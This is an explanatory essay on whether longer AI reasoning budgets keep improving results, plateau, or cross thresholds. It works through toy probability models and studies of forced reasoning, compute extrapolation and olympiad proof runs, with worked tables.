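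But a modest number of tries isn't enough to distinguish a problem with a one-in-a-million chance of being solved from an impossible one, so the forecast has to assume how the distribution looks at these very low chances, which matter most in a long run. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models solved none of the problems in a programming benchmark, even with 10,000 tries per problem.

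In the three-problem example, changing the hardest problem's q from 0.005 to 0 makes it impossible to solve but barely affects the average in short runs. The average is 18.3% instead of 18.5% after one block, and 46.7% instead of 48.3% after ten. No test on 30 problems would reliably detect differences that small. But after 100 blocks the average is 66.5% instead of 79.6%, and after 1,000 it has levelled off at two thirds instead of almost reaching 100%.

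A slowly rising average is also compatible with dramatic results on single problems. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* objects that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, though its author is unsure whether such thresholds exist. The geometric baseline allows for them, since the hardest problem in the table has a 0.5% chance of being solved after one block and a 99.3% chance after 1,000. So a famous proof found after three days doesn't refute the view, but success rates at several budgets might. OpenAI measured those rates for the unit distance problem.

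## The view that longer thinking soon stops helping

On this view, a model gets most of the benefit of thinking within minutes, and after that its accuracy levels off or falls. The geometric baseline is consistent with levelling off when the remaining problems are impossible for the model, but not with a fall, because another independent try never undoes an earlier success.

### Forcing models to keep thinking

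Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested three open models in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025). The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and were all trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Using the *s1* team's method, the researchers added "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop, and repeated this many times within the models' 32,000-token limit. The problems came from GSM-8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (harder competition problems) and the 2024 AIME.

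Accuracy rose and then fell for every model on every dataset as thinking got longer. Without being forced to think longer, the smallest model averaged 385 thinking tokens on the grade-school problems and got 82.2% right. Some forcing raised the average to 1,100 tokens and accuracy to 87.3%, but at 15,980 tokens accuracy was down to 70.3%. On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy rose slightly from 83.2% unforced, then fell to 78.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

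The researchers also used the 16,000 tokens for separate short attempts at the grade-school problems, with a majority vote. That raised accuracy about 10 points above the unforced score, while the single long chain lowered it to about 12 points below. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against lengthening a single chain than against using more compute.

*When More Thinking Hurts* used the same forcing method on two 32-billion-parameter models, s1-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The models attempted the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME with token budgets from 500 to 16,000, in steps of 500.

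| Thinking tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The DeepSeek model gained 8.7 points when tokens doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 but only 1.1 when they doubled from 8,000 to 16,000, so the curve clearly flattens and isn't log-linear.

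The evidence for the reversal is much weaker. A fall from 55.8% to 54.9% is about half of one problem out of 60, and the fall for s1-32B is about one problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* supports the reversal by counting answers that changed as the token budget grew. From 12,000 tokens onward, it lists 79 changes from right to wrong for the DeepSeek model and 24 from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers, but the model had only about 33 to lose, so the counts can't be what the paper says they are.

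Newer work finds that accuracy can decline even when models aren't forced to keep reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) asked six open models for an answer at successive points in their own reasoning. Averaged over the tests, accuracy at the end was 5.64 to 13.40 points below its peak, depending on the model. Some of that gap is probably noise, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. Most of the later steps didn't change accuracy.

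### How extra thinking could do harm

The most direct way longer thinking can hurt is by leading a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* examines 80 cases in which this happened. In 54 the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer, in 16 it tried another method and made a mistake, and in 10 the text became repetitive or unfocused.

Sometimes dropping a right answer is enough to make a model's accuracy plateau, even on problems it can solve. Suppose that in each block of thinking, a model with a wrong answer has a 10% chance of finding the right one, and a model with the right answer has a 5% chance of dropping it. Starting from zero, accuracy reaches 54% after ten blocks and 64% after twenty, and never passes 67% (10/(10 + 5)). If the model never dropped a right answer, the geometric baseline would give 65% and 88%. For accuracy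 to peak and then fall, these chances have to get worse as the chain grows.

A checker that saves the first correct proof removes the 5% and restores the baseline, so second-guessing should matter much less in Lean than in ordinary written proofs.

A model can also keep returning to an approach that has already failed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to problem framings it had already explored. It also cites a study of the opposite failure, in which models give up on ideas too early. When models in that study answered wrongly, they used 225% more tokens and switched approach far more often than when they answered correctly. I am cautious about such comparisons, though.

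Hard problems tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, so the long reasoning may not be causing the errors.

A third possibility is that models lose track during long reasoning. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that the model never catches, a chain of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding such errors. Irrelevant material can also distract a model during a long chain. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two items in a prompt padded with irrelevant mathematics. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time, fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. But the researchers designed these tasks to provoke failure, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

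Ghosal and colleagues favour a fourth explanation, that longer thinking makes a model's answers more scattered. They sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers are more scattered. On the grade-school problems, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average chain grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

Their toy model puts answers on a number line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ², the score follows a bell curve with variance s² around the right answer, and the two centres are a distance d apart. The expected score is

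exp(−d² / (2(s² + σ²))) / √(2π(s² + σ²))

This rises with σ² until s² + σ² = d², then falls. Some added scatter helps a model whose typical answer is far off, because more of its answers land near the right one by luck. It only hurts a model whose typical answer is already close. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from forcing are largely an illusion. The analogy is loose, since an AIME answer earns nothing for being close. The entropy measurements also don't establish what caused the fall, because a model that had lost track for some other reason would give scattered answers too.

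### A plateau in every release period

The broadest evidence that the gains from longer thinking level off comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project published by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had proposed banning training runs above a certain amount of compute. The ban would achieve little if a developer could make up for less training with unlimited thinking.

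The analysis combines published test runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It covers four tests: AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used, averaged the ten best scores in each band, and repeated this for the models released in each half-year.

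In every period, scores stopped rising past some number of tokens. The best-scoring run generally used more tokens as time went on, with the long-document test as the main exception. Newer models also scored higher at the same token count, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens did not consistently rise or fall over time.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the curves combine results from different models. The runs with the most tokens may come from models that ramble, so a dip there doesn't mean that any single model got worse by thinking longer. Ruiloba Portilla also notes that the data are sparse and leave out repeated sampling.

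In the same data, models trained with a tenth of the compute need about 25 times as much test-time compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score. The estimate is based on the tokens needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. These counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, but both 1.2 and 1.4 fall within an earlier estimate of one to two orders.

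The token counts appear to be totals for the whole test. If so, 1.6 million tokens is only about 8,100 per question, or under three minutes of thinking at 50 tokens a second. The rate also counts tokens, not operations, and a model with less training is often smaller and uses fewer operations per token. It would be a stretch to use this rate to estimate how many days of thinking could replace a larger training run.

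Epoch AI found that repeated attempts by a single model brought diminishing gains on harder mathematics. It ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times at medium effort and counted the problems solved at least once. The count grew more slowly than a log-linear curve and seemed to be approaching a ceiling below 50% of the problems. Pooling every run of every model it had on file raised the total to 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that the total would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. This looks like the three-problem example with the hardest problem's q set to zero. But the ceiling was for 2025 models making repeated attempts, not longer ones.

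### Whether the decline appears in frontier models

The "Wait" experiments used small models and short budgets. At 50 tokens a second, a single chain would reach 16,000 tokens in a little over five minutes and 810,000 in a 4.5-hour olympiad session. Forcing also pushes a model far beyond the length at which it was trained to stop, to about 40 times that length in the grade-school example. Some training methods produce models that keep improving beyond their training budgets, so the peak may depend on the training.

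The 12,000-token peak doesn't hold for all models and problems. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 10.0% on AIME problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 56.7% with 32,000. Much of the gain presumably came from letting the model finish, since the limits cut answers off.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* has the best comparison of the 2026 models on contest mathematics, using AIME 2026. Seven of the eight models had their best score, or tied for it, at the highest effort tested. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 97.3% to 95.3%, a difference of six answers out of 300. This is fairly good evidence that longer thinking does not soon start to lower scores on contest problems. It provides little evidence about whether scores level off, because several models were close to a perfect score, and the researchers skipped the "max" setting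 on the proprietary models due to its price.

Reversals are easier to find outside mathematics:

- **Command-line tasks:** *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.4% to 82.0% between its two highest settings, losing eight tasks and gaining five. Each task ran only once per setting, so this could be chance.
- **Physical reasoning from images:** In *CaveBench* (2026), high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%.
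- **Business data analysis:** In *Argo-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium. Qwen also accounted for all 65 runs that filled the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.
- **Particle physics analysis:** In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% at high effort and 38% at maximum, but with only three sessions at each setting the difference could easily be noise.

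Second-guessing also occurs in stronger models. FutureSearch, which tests models on web research, blames it for the poor returns to higher effort on those tasks, but says that longer reasoning does help in competition mathematics.

None of these tests forces a 2026 frontier model to keep thinking about mathematics for hours. Outsiders can't easily run the "Wait" experiment on closed models, because the developers hide the reasoning and control when it ends. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models failed problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, but that is equally consistent with a plateau and with slow improvement.

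In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models up to 10 million tokens per attempt, ten times the usual limit, on 12 FrontierMath problems. Scores kept improving past the usual limit. The UK AI Security Institute team also warns that features of the test, such as a time limit or a cap on the number of turns, can cause an apparent plateau.

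However, the curves are cumulative, so they could level off but never fall. Each model call was also limited to 16,000 thinking tokens, and a summary replaced the earlier text when it got too long. The result supports long runs made of many short stretches of thinking, but doesn't show what happens in one unbroken chain.

The olympiad experiment by Hasan and colleagues, which allowed up to 1.6 million tokens per run, has the same limitation, because a later wrong proof doesn't cancel an earlier correct one. It does show another way that longer thinking can stop helping. A run could end early once the model had checked its proof twice in a row and found no gap. Of 171 unaided runs by Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, 38 stopped this way without a valid proof at any checkpoint, compared with none for GPT-5.5. A bigger budget wouldn't have helped those 38 runs, because they ended before using up the one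 they had.

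## The view that long runs reach results short runs cannot

If some problems need a minimum amount of connected thinking, a long run could solve problems that no number of short runs would. Extending runs past that minimum would then improve results more than the short-run trend suggests, because short runs solve none of these problems. The argument for this view rests partly on how developers train recent models and partly on the structure of long proofs.

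### Thinking for longer than in training

During reinforcement learning, a model uses a limited amount of compute on each practice problem. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether that amount also limits how much compute the trained model can benefit from. If a model never used more than 100,000 tokens on a problem in training, its results might stop improving past 100,000 tokens, or they might keep improving at a million or a billion, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. The distinction applies to any way of using compute that a model learns in training, such as writing longer chains of reasoning or working in larger teams of agents.

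Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not extrapolate, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several problems from the 2024 AIME, R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, peaked and then fell, which fits Tillman's view of R1. But the test grouped responses by the length R1 happened to write, so the longest responses may be attempts that had already gone wrong.

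One unusually long practice problem would raise the training maximum without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore measures from N, a level of compute per problem chosen so that problems above it account for at most 1% of all training compute. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. Tillman's guess is that in many cases it is between 1,000 and 1,000,000, or that there is no ceiling at all. The slope is the number p in

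performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

where C is an amount of compute above N, and f is the curve fitted to results below N. Suppose a model scores 40% at N, on a curve that gains 30 points per tenfold increase. The curve predicts 70% at 10N. If the model actually scores 55%, p is 0.5.

The short-run curve continues unchanged if p = 1 and goes flat if p = 0. A long run exceeds the curve only if p is above 1. Tillman expects p to shrink as compute increases far beyond N, so compute extrapolation alone is a better argument against an early plateau than for surprisingly large gains.

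Tillman expects the ceiling and slope to improve as laboratories get better at using many agents and at context management (deciding what a model keeps, summarises or discards as its working grows). Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives an example of why context management matters. Models running a simulated vending machine business sometimes behaved erratically and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Naam (2026), however, doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains.

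Tillman also concedes that outsiders can't see most of this, because they don't know how much compute each training problem used. Without that figure, N, they can't calculate p for a laboratory's models.

### Training a small model to extrapolate

Academic researchers can measure this on small open models because they control the training. *e3* (Setlur, Yang et al., 2025) first tested several existing models with up to 32,000 tokens, roughly 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets. On AIME 2025, the models gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

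They then trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, starting with easy problems and 8,000 tokens and moving to harder problems and 16,000. The trained model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens and scored 43.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 35.5% for the original model.

The method relies on reinforcement learning making every token of a wrong attempt less likely, including the token that ends it, so the model becomes more inclined to continue and check its work again. The training budget has to be large enough to allow this. A model trained with a 4,000-token budget learned to stop early and gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Starting with a 16,000-token budget made training unstable, and the resulting model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained with a budget of only 8,000.

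Longer reasoning also helped only when the model could check its own answers. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, checking an equation is easier than finding one. Models trained with budgets of 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times those budgets. On multiplication of long numbers, which the starting model rarely checked, a 16-fold increase in budget added at most two points. After the researchers fine-tuned that model on worked examples containing checks, it kept improving beyond its training budget.

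Setlur and colleagues explain the result by modelling a solver that guesses repeatedly, with the same chance of being right each time, and recognises the right answer when it appears. This is the geometric baseline with all the tries inside one chain, so the explanation works even if no problem is out of reach of short runs. *e3* is still good evidence that training can postpone a plateau. The gain also shrank when both models had many tries. With 32 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 67.2% of AIME 2025 at least once and the original 65.2%, a difference of less than one problem.

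Evidence about later and larger models is less direct. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, joelbkr recalls that the best models of April 2025 levelled off after a few hours on a machine-learning benchmark, and expects models from April 2026 to make good use of much larger budgets. Ruiloba Portilla's finding that the best-scoring runs used more tokens over time supports this expectation. METR sees some reason to think that new models improve most on earlier ones at high spending, where they reach scores that the earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

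All of this fits Tillman's dates. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that developers raised the training budgets and the models still stopped improving near those budgets.

### Why a long proof could have a threshold

Suppose a model needs at least 50,000 tokens to work out a certain proof, and each attempt starts from scratch. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per attempt, even a thousand attempts, using 40 million tokens in total, would all fail. A single attempt with a limit of 60,000 might well succeed. As the limit rises, the success rate for this problem stays at zero until 50,000 tokens, then jumps to a high level.

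The geometric baseline does not produce the step because it holds q, the chance of success per block, fixed, but here q depends on block length. In practice the length needed would vary between attempts, so the step would become a steep rise. If that length varied by 20% either way, the rise would span a 1.5-fold increase in budget, compared with about thirtyfold under the geometric baseline.

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved something close to this view for an artificial task involving graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The model receives a shuffled list of a graph's lines, a starting point and two possible end points, and has to work out which end point is connected to the start. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

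In the simplest version, the graph is two separate paths, each L lines long. The analysis assumes that each step of reasoning can look up the neighbours of only one point. L − 1 lookups always solve the problem, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, accuracy is exactly 50%, no better than guessing. For paths of 100 lines, these thresholds are 99 and 49 lookups. The points have random labels, so tracing part of a path gives no hint about where it ends. In tests of existing reasoning models on this task, majority voting didn't help below a minimum chain length.

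The exponential gap comes from a second version with a row of d junctions, where a short route and a long one lead from each junction to the next. A model that can't see ahead has to guess which is shorter. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that a chain with more lookups than the shortest overall route requires can still beat a coin flip by only a margin that shrinks exponentially as d grows. Voting can amplify a small margin, but it takes about 460 votes to reach two-thirds accuracy if each attempt is right 51% of the time, and about 46,000 if each is right 50.1% of the time. A single chain is very likely to succeed if it has a few more lookups than it would need to take the long route every time.

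The researchers also trained small models on a version with dead ends. A model trained on complete searches, including wrong turns, always found a valid path through five stages. A model trained only on shortest routes never found one when it gave its single most likely answer. When it sampled answers instead, its chance of success matched 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) for d stages, which is 1 in 768 for five stages and 1 in 786,432 for ten. By the geometric formula, the model would need nearly 1,800 attempts to have a 90% chance of solving the five-stage version at least once. Repeated short chains therefore behaved as the baseline predicts, and the long chain did better because its q was much higher.

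### Whether real mathematics works this way

A long proof resembles the graph task when each step depends on the one before. A model must find a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one, before it can use it, and voting among attempts doesn't help if none of them found the lemma.

But in the graph task the random labels rule out shortcuts, whereas a mathematician may find an idea that replaces ten pages of calculation. The graph task also has a known method that always works if the model has room to carry it out. An open problem usually has no known method, and finding a strategy may depend more on luck across many attempts than on the length of any one attempt, even if writing out the proof afterwards takes a minimum length. Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tasks they studied, and they found that once the chains were long enough, running more of them was a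 better use of compute than making them longer.

The short chains in the theorem share no information. A model that saves a proven lemma to a file, however, can start its next chain from that lemma. The total work must then reach the threshold, but no single chain has to. This matters for the largest runs, in which thousands of agents exchanged messages.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several responses to the same question and found that the shortest were right more often. On tests of contest mathematics, choosing the shortest response raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points over choosing at random. This seems at first to contradict the view that long runs reach results short runs cannot. Because the comparison was between responses to the same question, harder questions can't explain both the length and the errors.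 But luck could explain the result, since an attempt that hits on the right idea early will be both short and correct, and cutting the other attempts off at the same length wouldn't make them right.

### Averages, harnesses and selected successes

Even if every problem had a sharp threshold, the average test score could still rise steadily with budget. If 12 hypothetical problems had thresholds spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10,000 and 10 million tokens, each tenfold increase in budget would add four solved problems, and the score would follow a straight line on that scale. AISI, the UK institute, found a similar steady rise across its cybersecurity tasks, although models solved about 8% of the tasks only at high budgets. Those tasks might have thresholds, or models might succeed on them so rarely that they needed many tries.

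A defender can reasonably reply that the average is irrelevant to an open problem, since it matters only whether a run can solve that problem at all. But a defender who argues this way gives up the prediction that long runs will beat the short-run curve on a whole test. That prediction would require many problems to have thresholds just beyond the budgets already tested.

An upward bend in the curve wouldn't prove that long runs reach results short runs cannot. According to METR, returns sometimes follow a power law, where each tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor. A score that went from 5% to 10% to 20% to 40% would rise far above a straight line through its first two points. But the geometric baseline also bends upward while success is rare, as it does for the hardest problem in the earlier three-problem example, even with no threshold and no improvement in the model's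 thinking.

Another objection is that a day-long result may depend on both the model and its harness, the program that restarts the model, stores its notes and summarises its work. If a model can only run for a day inside a harness, comparing that run with a short run of the bare model changes both the length of the run and the presence of the harness. Using the same harness at every budget makes the comparison fair, but does not show how much the harness contributed. AISI could not separate the harness's contribution to its gains from the model's, though models with the same type of harness differed in how well they used large budgets.

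The famous successes are also a selected sample, and a success after a long run doesn't by itself show that a shorter run would have failed. Redwood Research's distinction between longer thinking and larger tasks applies here too. In the graph task, a path twice as long needs about twice as many lookups.

### Questions that separate the three views

- **Do short runs predict long ones?** With the same model, harness and problems, the first view expects results at several hours to fall on the curve from shorter runs. The plateau view expects them to fall below it, and the threshold view expects them to rise above it, mainly through problems with no short-run successes.
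- **How steep is the curve for a single problem?** Repeated independent chances produce a gradual climb and thresholds a sudden one.
- **Can many short attempts match one long attempt that uses the same total compute?** If they can, there is no need to suppose a threshold.
- **Do the gains stop near the training budget?** If they do, progress on long runs comes mostly from longer training, and extra time on an older model won't substitute for it.
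- **How much depends on checking and note-keeping?** A plateau that disappears when a better checker chooses the answer was not a limit on the model's ability to find proofs.
- **How do success rates on research problems change with budget when the failures are counted?** Several budgets on the same list of problems would be far more informative than any number of single successes.

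## A controlled test of whether short proof attempts predict long ones

In a 2026 lecture quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that the evidence on AI and open problems has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Olympiad problems are easier to experiment on, because they have known solutions and a laboratory can test a model on the same problem many times. In October 2026, Hasan and colleagues published such an experiment with budgets lasting hours. They measured how often four models proved olympiad problems in short attempts, used those results to forecast longer attempts, and compared the forecasts with real runs.

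### The problems, the budgets and the grader

The test has 57 problems. The researchers collected 35 of them from 2026 contests and named this set AOBench, for Advanced Olympiad Benchmark. It includes three problems from that year's IMO and twelve from China's team selection test. The other 22 problems come from IMO-ProofBench Advanced, an older set of similar difficulty. The researchers left out geometry because models tend to turn geometry problems into long algebraic calculations that people can't realistically check.

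The four models were Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All used the same harness, could run code, and had no web access. The team counted budgets in blocks of 200,000 output tokens, or a little over an hour at 50 tokens a second. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that a much smaller model, working on the 2026 USA olympiad, used a median of 106,000 tokens for a first draft and 83,000 for a revision, so a block would hold about one of each for that model.

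Each trial had a budget of eight blocks, or 1.6 million tokens. The budget went to one eight-block attempt, two four-block attempts, or eight one-block attempts. Muse and GPT-5.5 also made four two-block attempts. With three trials per problem, each model had 171 trials for each way of splitting the budget. During an attempt, the model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its proof, and the team graded the latest complete version at the end of every block.

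Another 171 runs per model measured how well the model could carry out a proof strategy it didn't have to find, because the prompt included a correct one in at most 25 words. For a Romanian problem about whether a certain infinite sequence of integers can exist, the strategy was to show that each running total divides the cube of the previous one, and then compare powers of primes. GPT-5.5 turned this into a complete proof that differed slightly from the reference solution.

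GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs against reference solutions. It gave 7 for a complete proof, 6 or 5 for a proof with one or two small local defects, and 0 for anything else. A score of 5 or more counted as solved. A panel of IMO medallists then marked 50 of the proofs without seeing the automated scores, and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 cases on whether the problem was solved. In the other two, GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected a proof that the medallists accepted.

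The medallists confirmed all 36 of the passes they checked, but a sample of 36 could easily miss an error rate of a few percent. Wrongly accepted proofs would inflate the success rate of long runs most, because a run needs only one passing checkpoint to count as a success. If each wrong proof had an independent 2% chance of passing, an eight-block run that produced only wrong proofs would have a 15% chance of counting as a success.

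Other evidence on model graders is less encouraging. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had 20 models mark 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA olympiad. People had planted subtle errors in the solutions. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. But the task required a mark from 0 to 7, which is harder than deciding between pass and fail, and even the experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time.

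### Finding a strategy, then carrying it out

The geometric baseline doesn't account for the possibility that an unfinished attempt already contains the right idea and only needs more time. Hasan and colleagues therefore split success into discovery (finding a workable strategy) and execution (turning it into a proof).

Let α be the chance that a model finds a workable strategy in a given block, if it has not found one already. The chance that it first finds one in block k is α(1 − α)^(k−1), because it has to miss k − 1 times and then succeed. Let ε(ℓ) be the chance of completing the proof within ℓ blocks, counting the block in which the model found the strategy. If the budget is K blocks, a strategy found in block k leaves K − k + 1 blocks for execution. Adding up the possibilities gives the chance of success:

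s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) ε(K − k + 1), summed over k = 1, …, K

Suppose that α = 0.1 and that ε is 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1 for one to four blocks. One block succeeds 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the time. For four blocks, the sum has four parts:

| Strategy first found in | Chance of that | Blocks available | Chance of finishing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 10.0% | 4 | 100% | 10.0% |
| Block 2 | 9.0% | 3 | 100% | 9.0% |
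| Block 3 | 8.1% | 2 | 80% | 6.5% |
| Block 4 | 7.3% | 1 | 50% | 3.6% |

The total is 29%. The geometric baseline uses only the 5% and predicts 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%.

The same 5% success rate can also lead to a result below the baseline. If ε stayed at 0.5 however long the model worked, because the model could never complete half of its strategies, four blocks would succeed only 17% of the time. After eight blocks, the chance of success is 53% if execution improves, 34% on the baseline and 28% if ε stays at 0.5. So even a perfectly measured short-run success rate doesn't determine whether long runs will match, exceed or fall below the baseline.

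The team estimated ε from the runs with sketches, and estimated q, the one-block success rate, from the 24 short attempts per problem. Since q = α × ε(1), dividing q by ε(1) gives α. For instance, if 6 of 24 short attempts succeed and two of the three sketch runs finish in their first block, α is 0.25 ÷ (2/3) = 0.375. Three sketch runs are very few, so the team prefers a version that pulls each problem's estimates towards the pattern across all 57 problems. The forecasts below use this version unless stated otherwise.

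The method assumes that a model executes a supplied strategy about as well as one it finds itself. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*. They gave two small models strategies taken from existing solutions to competition problems, and found that how often a strategy appeared in solutions was a poor guide to whether it helped as a hint. Some kinds of strategy worked better when taken from human solutions, and others when taken from a model's.

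Hasan and colleagues tested whether the choice of sketch affected the results by replacing the sketches for 38 problems with sketches of different valid proofs. Opus then solved the problem in 82 of 114 one-block runs instead of 88, while Muse did so in 66 instead of 58. These differences are small, so the choice of sketch probably didn't affect the results much. The content of the sketch did matter, though. On AOBench, Opus succeeded in 45 of 105 one-block runs without a sketch, 41 with a sketch meant for another problem, and 73 with the right one.

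### When splitting a budget costs nothing

Two propositions in the paper address whether to spend a budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones. The first covers a model that always executes a strategy within the block where it finds it, so ε(1) = 1. An attempt of K blocks then fails only if no block produces a strategy, which has probability (1 − α)^K. N such attempts all fail with probability (1 − α)^(NK). This depends only on the total number of blocks, so eight one-block attempts are as likely to succeed as one eight-block attempt.

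The second proposition covers execution that improves with time. If discovery is rare enough, one long attempt is better than dividing the same time equally among shorter attempts. When α is tiny, s(K) is approximately α × [ε(1) + … + ε(K)]. With the values from the example, and ε staying at 1 from the third block on, eight separate blocks succeed with probability about 8 × 0.5α = 4α, while one eight-block attempt succeeds with probability about (0.5 + 0.8 + 6)α = 7.3α. Both give eight chances to find the idea, but the long attempt usually leaves more time to use it.

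The advantage doesn't require α to be very small. With α = 0.1, the full formula gives these chances for the same eight blocks:

| Split | Chance of at least one proof |
|---|---|
| Eight attempts of one block | 34% |
| Four attempts of two blocks | 41% |
| Two attempts of four blocks | 50% |
| One attempt of eight blocks | 53% |

But the order can reverse when a model finds strategies easily. For example, a model might always find a strategy at once, and complete it 50% of the time within one block and 60% of the time at any longer length. One long attempt would succeed 60% of the time, while at least one of eight short attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time, because each restart gives the model another chance at a strategy it can complete.

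### How close the forecasts came

With a sketch, GPT-5.5 solved 162 of 171 runs within one block and 168 within eight. Its execution was almost certain from the start, so the first proposition roughly applies, and its results without a sketch followed the geometric baseline. Opus gained more from extra time, rising from 113 to 153 of 171 runs solved with a sketch. For a single long attempt by Opus, the discovery–execution formula reduced the forecast error from 7.16 solved runs to 2.87.

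The errors below are root-mean-square differences between forecast and actual solved runs, out of 171, across the checkpoints:

| Model | Success in one block | One long attempt: baseline error | One long attempt: formula error | Two attempts: baseline error | Two attempts: formula error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 27.0% | 8.26 | 6.25 | 5.61 | 5.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 3.96 | 3.93 | 2.83 | 2.16 |
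| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 2.40 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 3.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.6% | 7.16 | 2.87 | 9.16 | 2.96 |

The baseline's errors are fairly small in absolute terms. A miss of 7.16 runs out of 171 is about four percentage points, and its worst result in the table is off by about five. For these models and problems, treating each extra hour as another independent chance comes close to predicting the observed result. That counts against both an early plateau and a large jump in average performance between one block and eight, though an average could hide a few problems that do plateau or jump.

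GPT-5.5's results only weakly support the baseline, because the model solved four-fifths of the problems in one block, which left little to forecast. GPT-5.4 is a better test because it solved fewer than half in one block. The baseline's forecast for it was still off by only about two percentage points.

The formula is clearly better than the baseline only for Opus. Across both splits in the table, the 95% interval for its reduction in error is 2.29 to 5.95 solved runs. The intervals for Muse and GPT-5.4 include zero, and for GPT-5.5 the formula did slightly worse than a similarly smoothed version of the baseline.

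The improvement for Opus also appears where the theory predicts it. On 29 problems, all three sketch runs succeeded in the first block, and the baseline's forecasts were already good. On the other 28, the number of successful sketch runs rose from 26 to 66 out of 84 over the eight blocks, and the unsmoothed formula reduced the error for one long attempt from 5.50 to 1.86.

### Why Muse Spark was harder to forecast

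The formula's largest error came when Muse made four attempts of two blocks each. It predicted that 78.5 of 171 trials would succeed, and 93 did. Most of the error came from the first block. Muse succeeded in 27.0% of its one-block attempts, but 34.8% of its two-block attempts had already succeeded after one block. When the team used 34.8% in the formula, the forecast rose to 94.4.

The prompt stated the total budget for the attempt, so Muse may have worked differently when it had more time. The team did not test this explanation. If it is right, a short run differs from the start of a long one, and extrapolating from short runs can give wrong predictions even when nothing unusual happens later in the long run.

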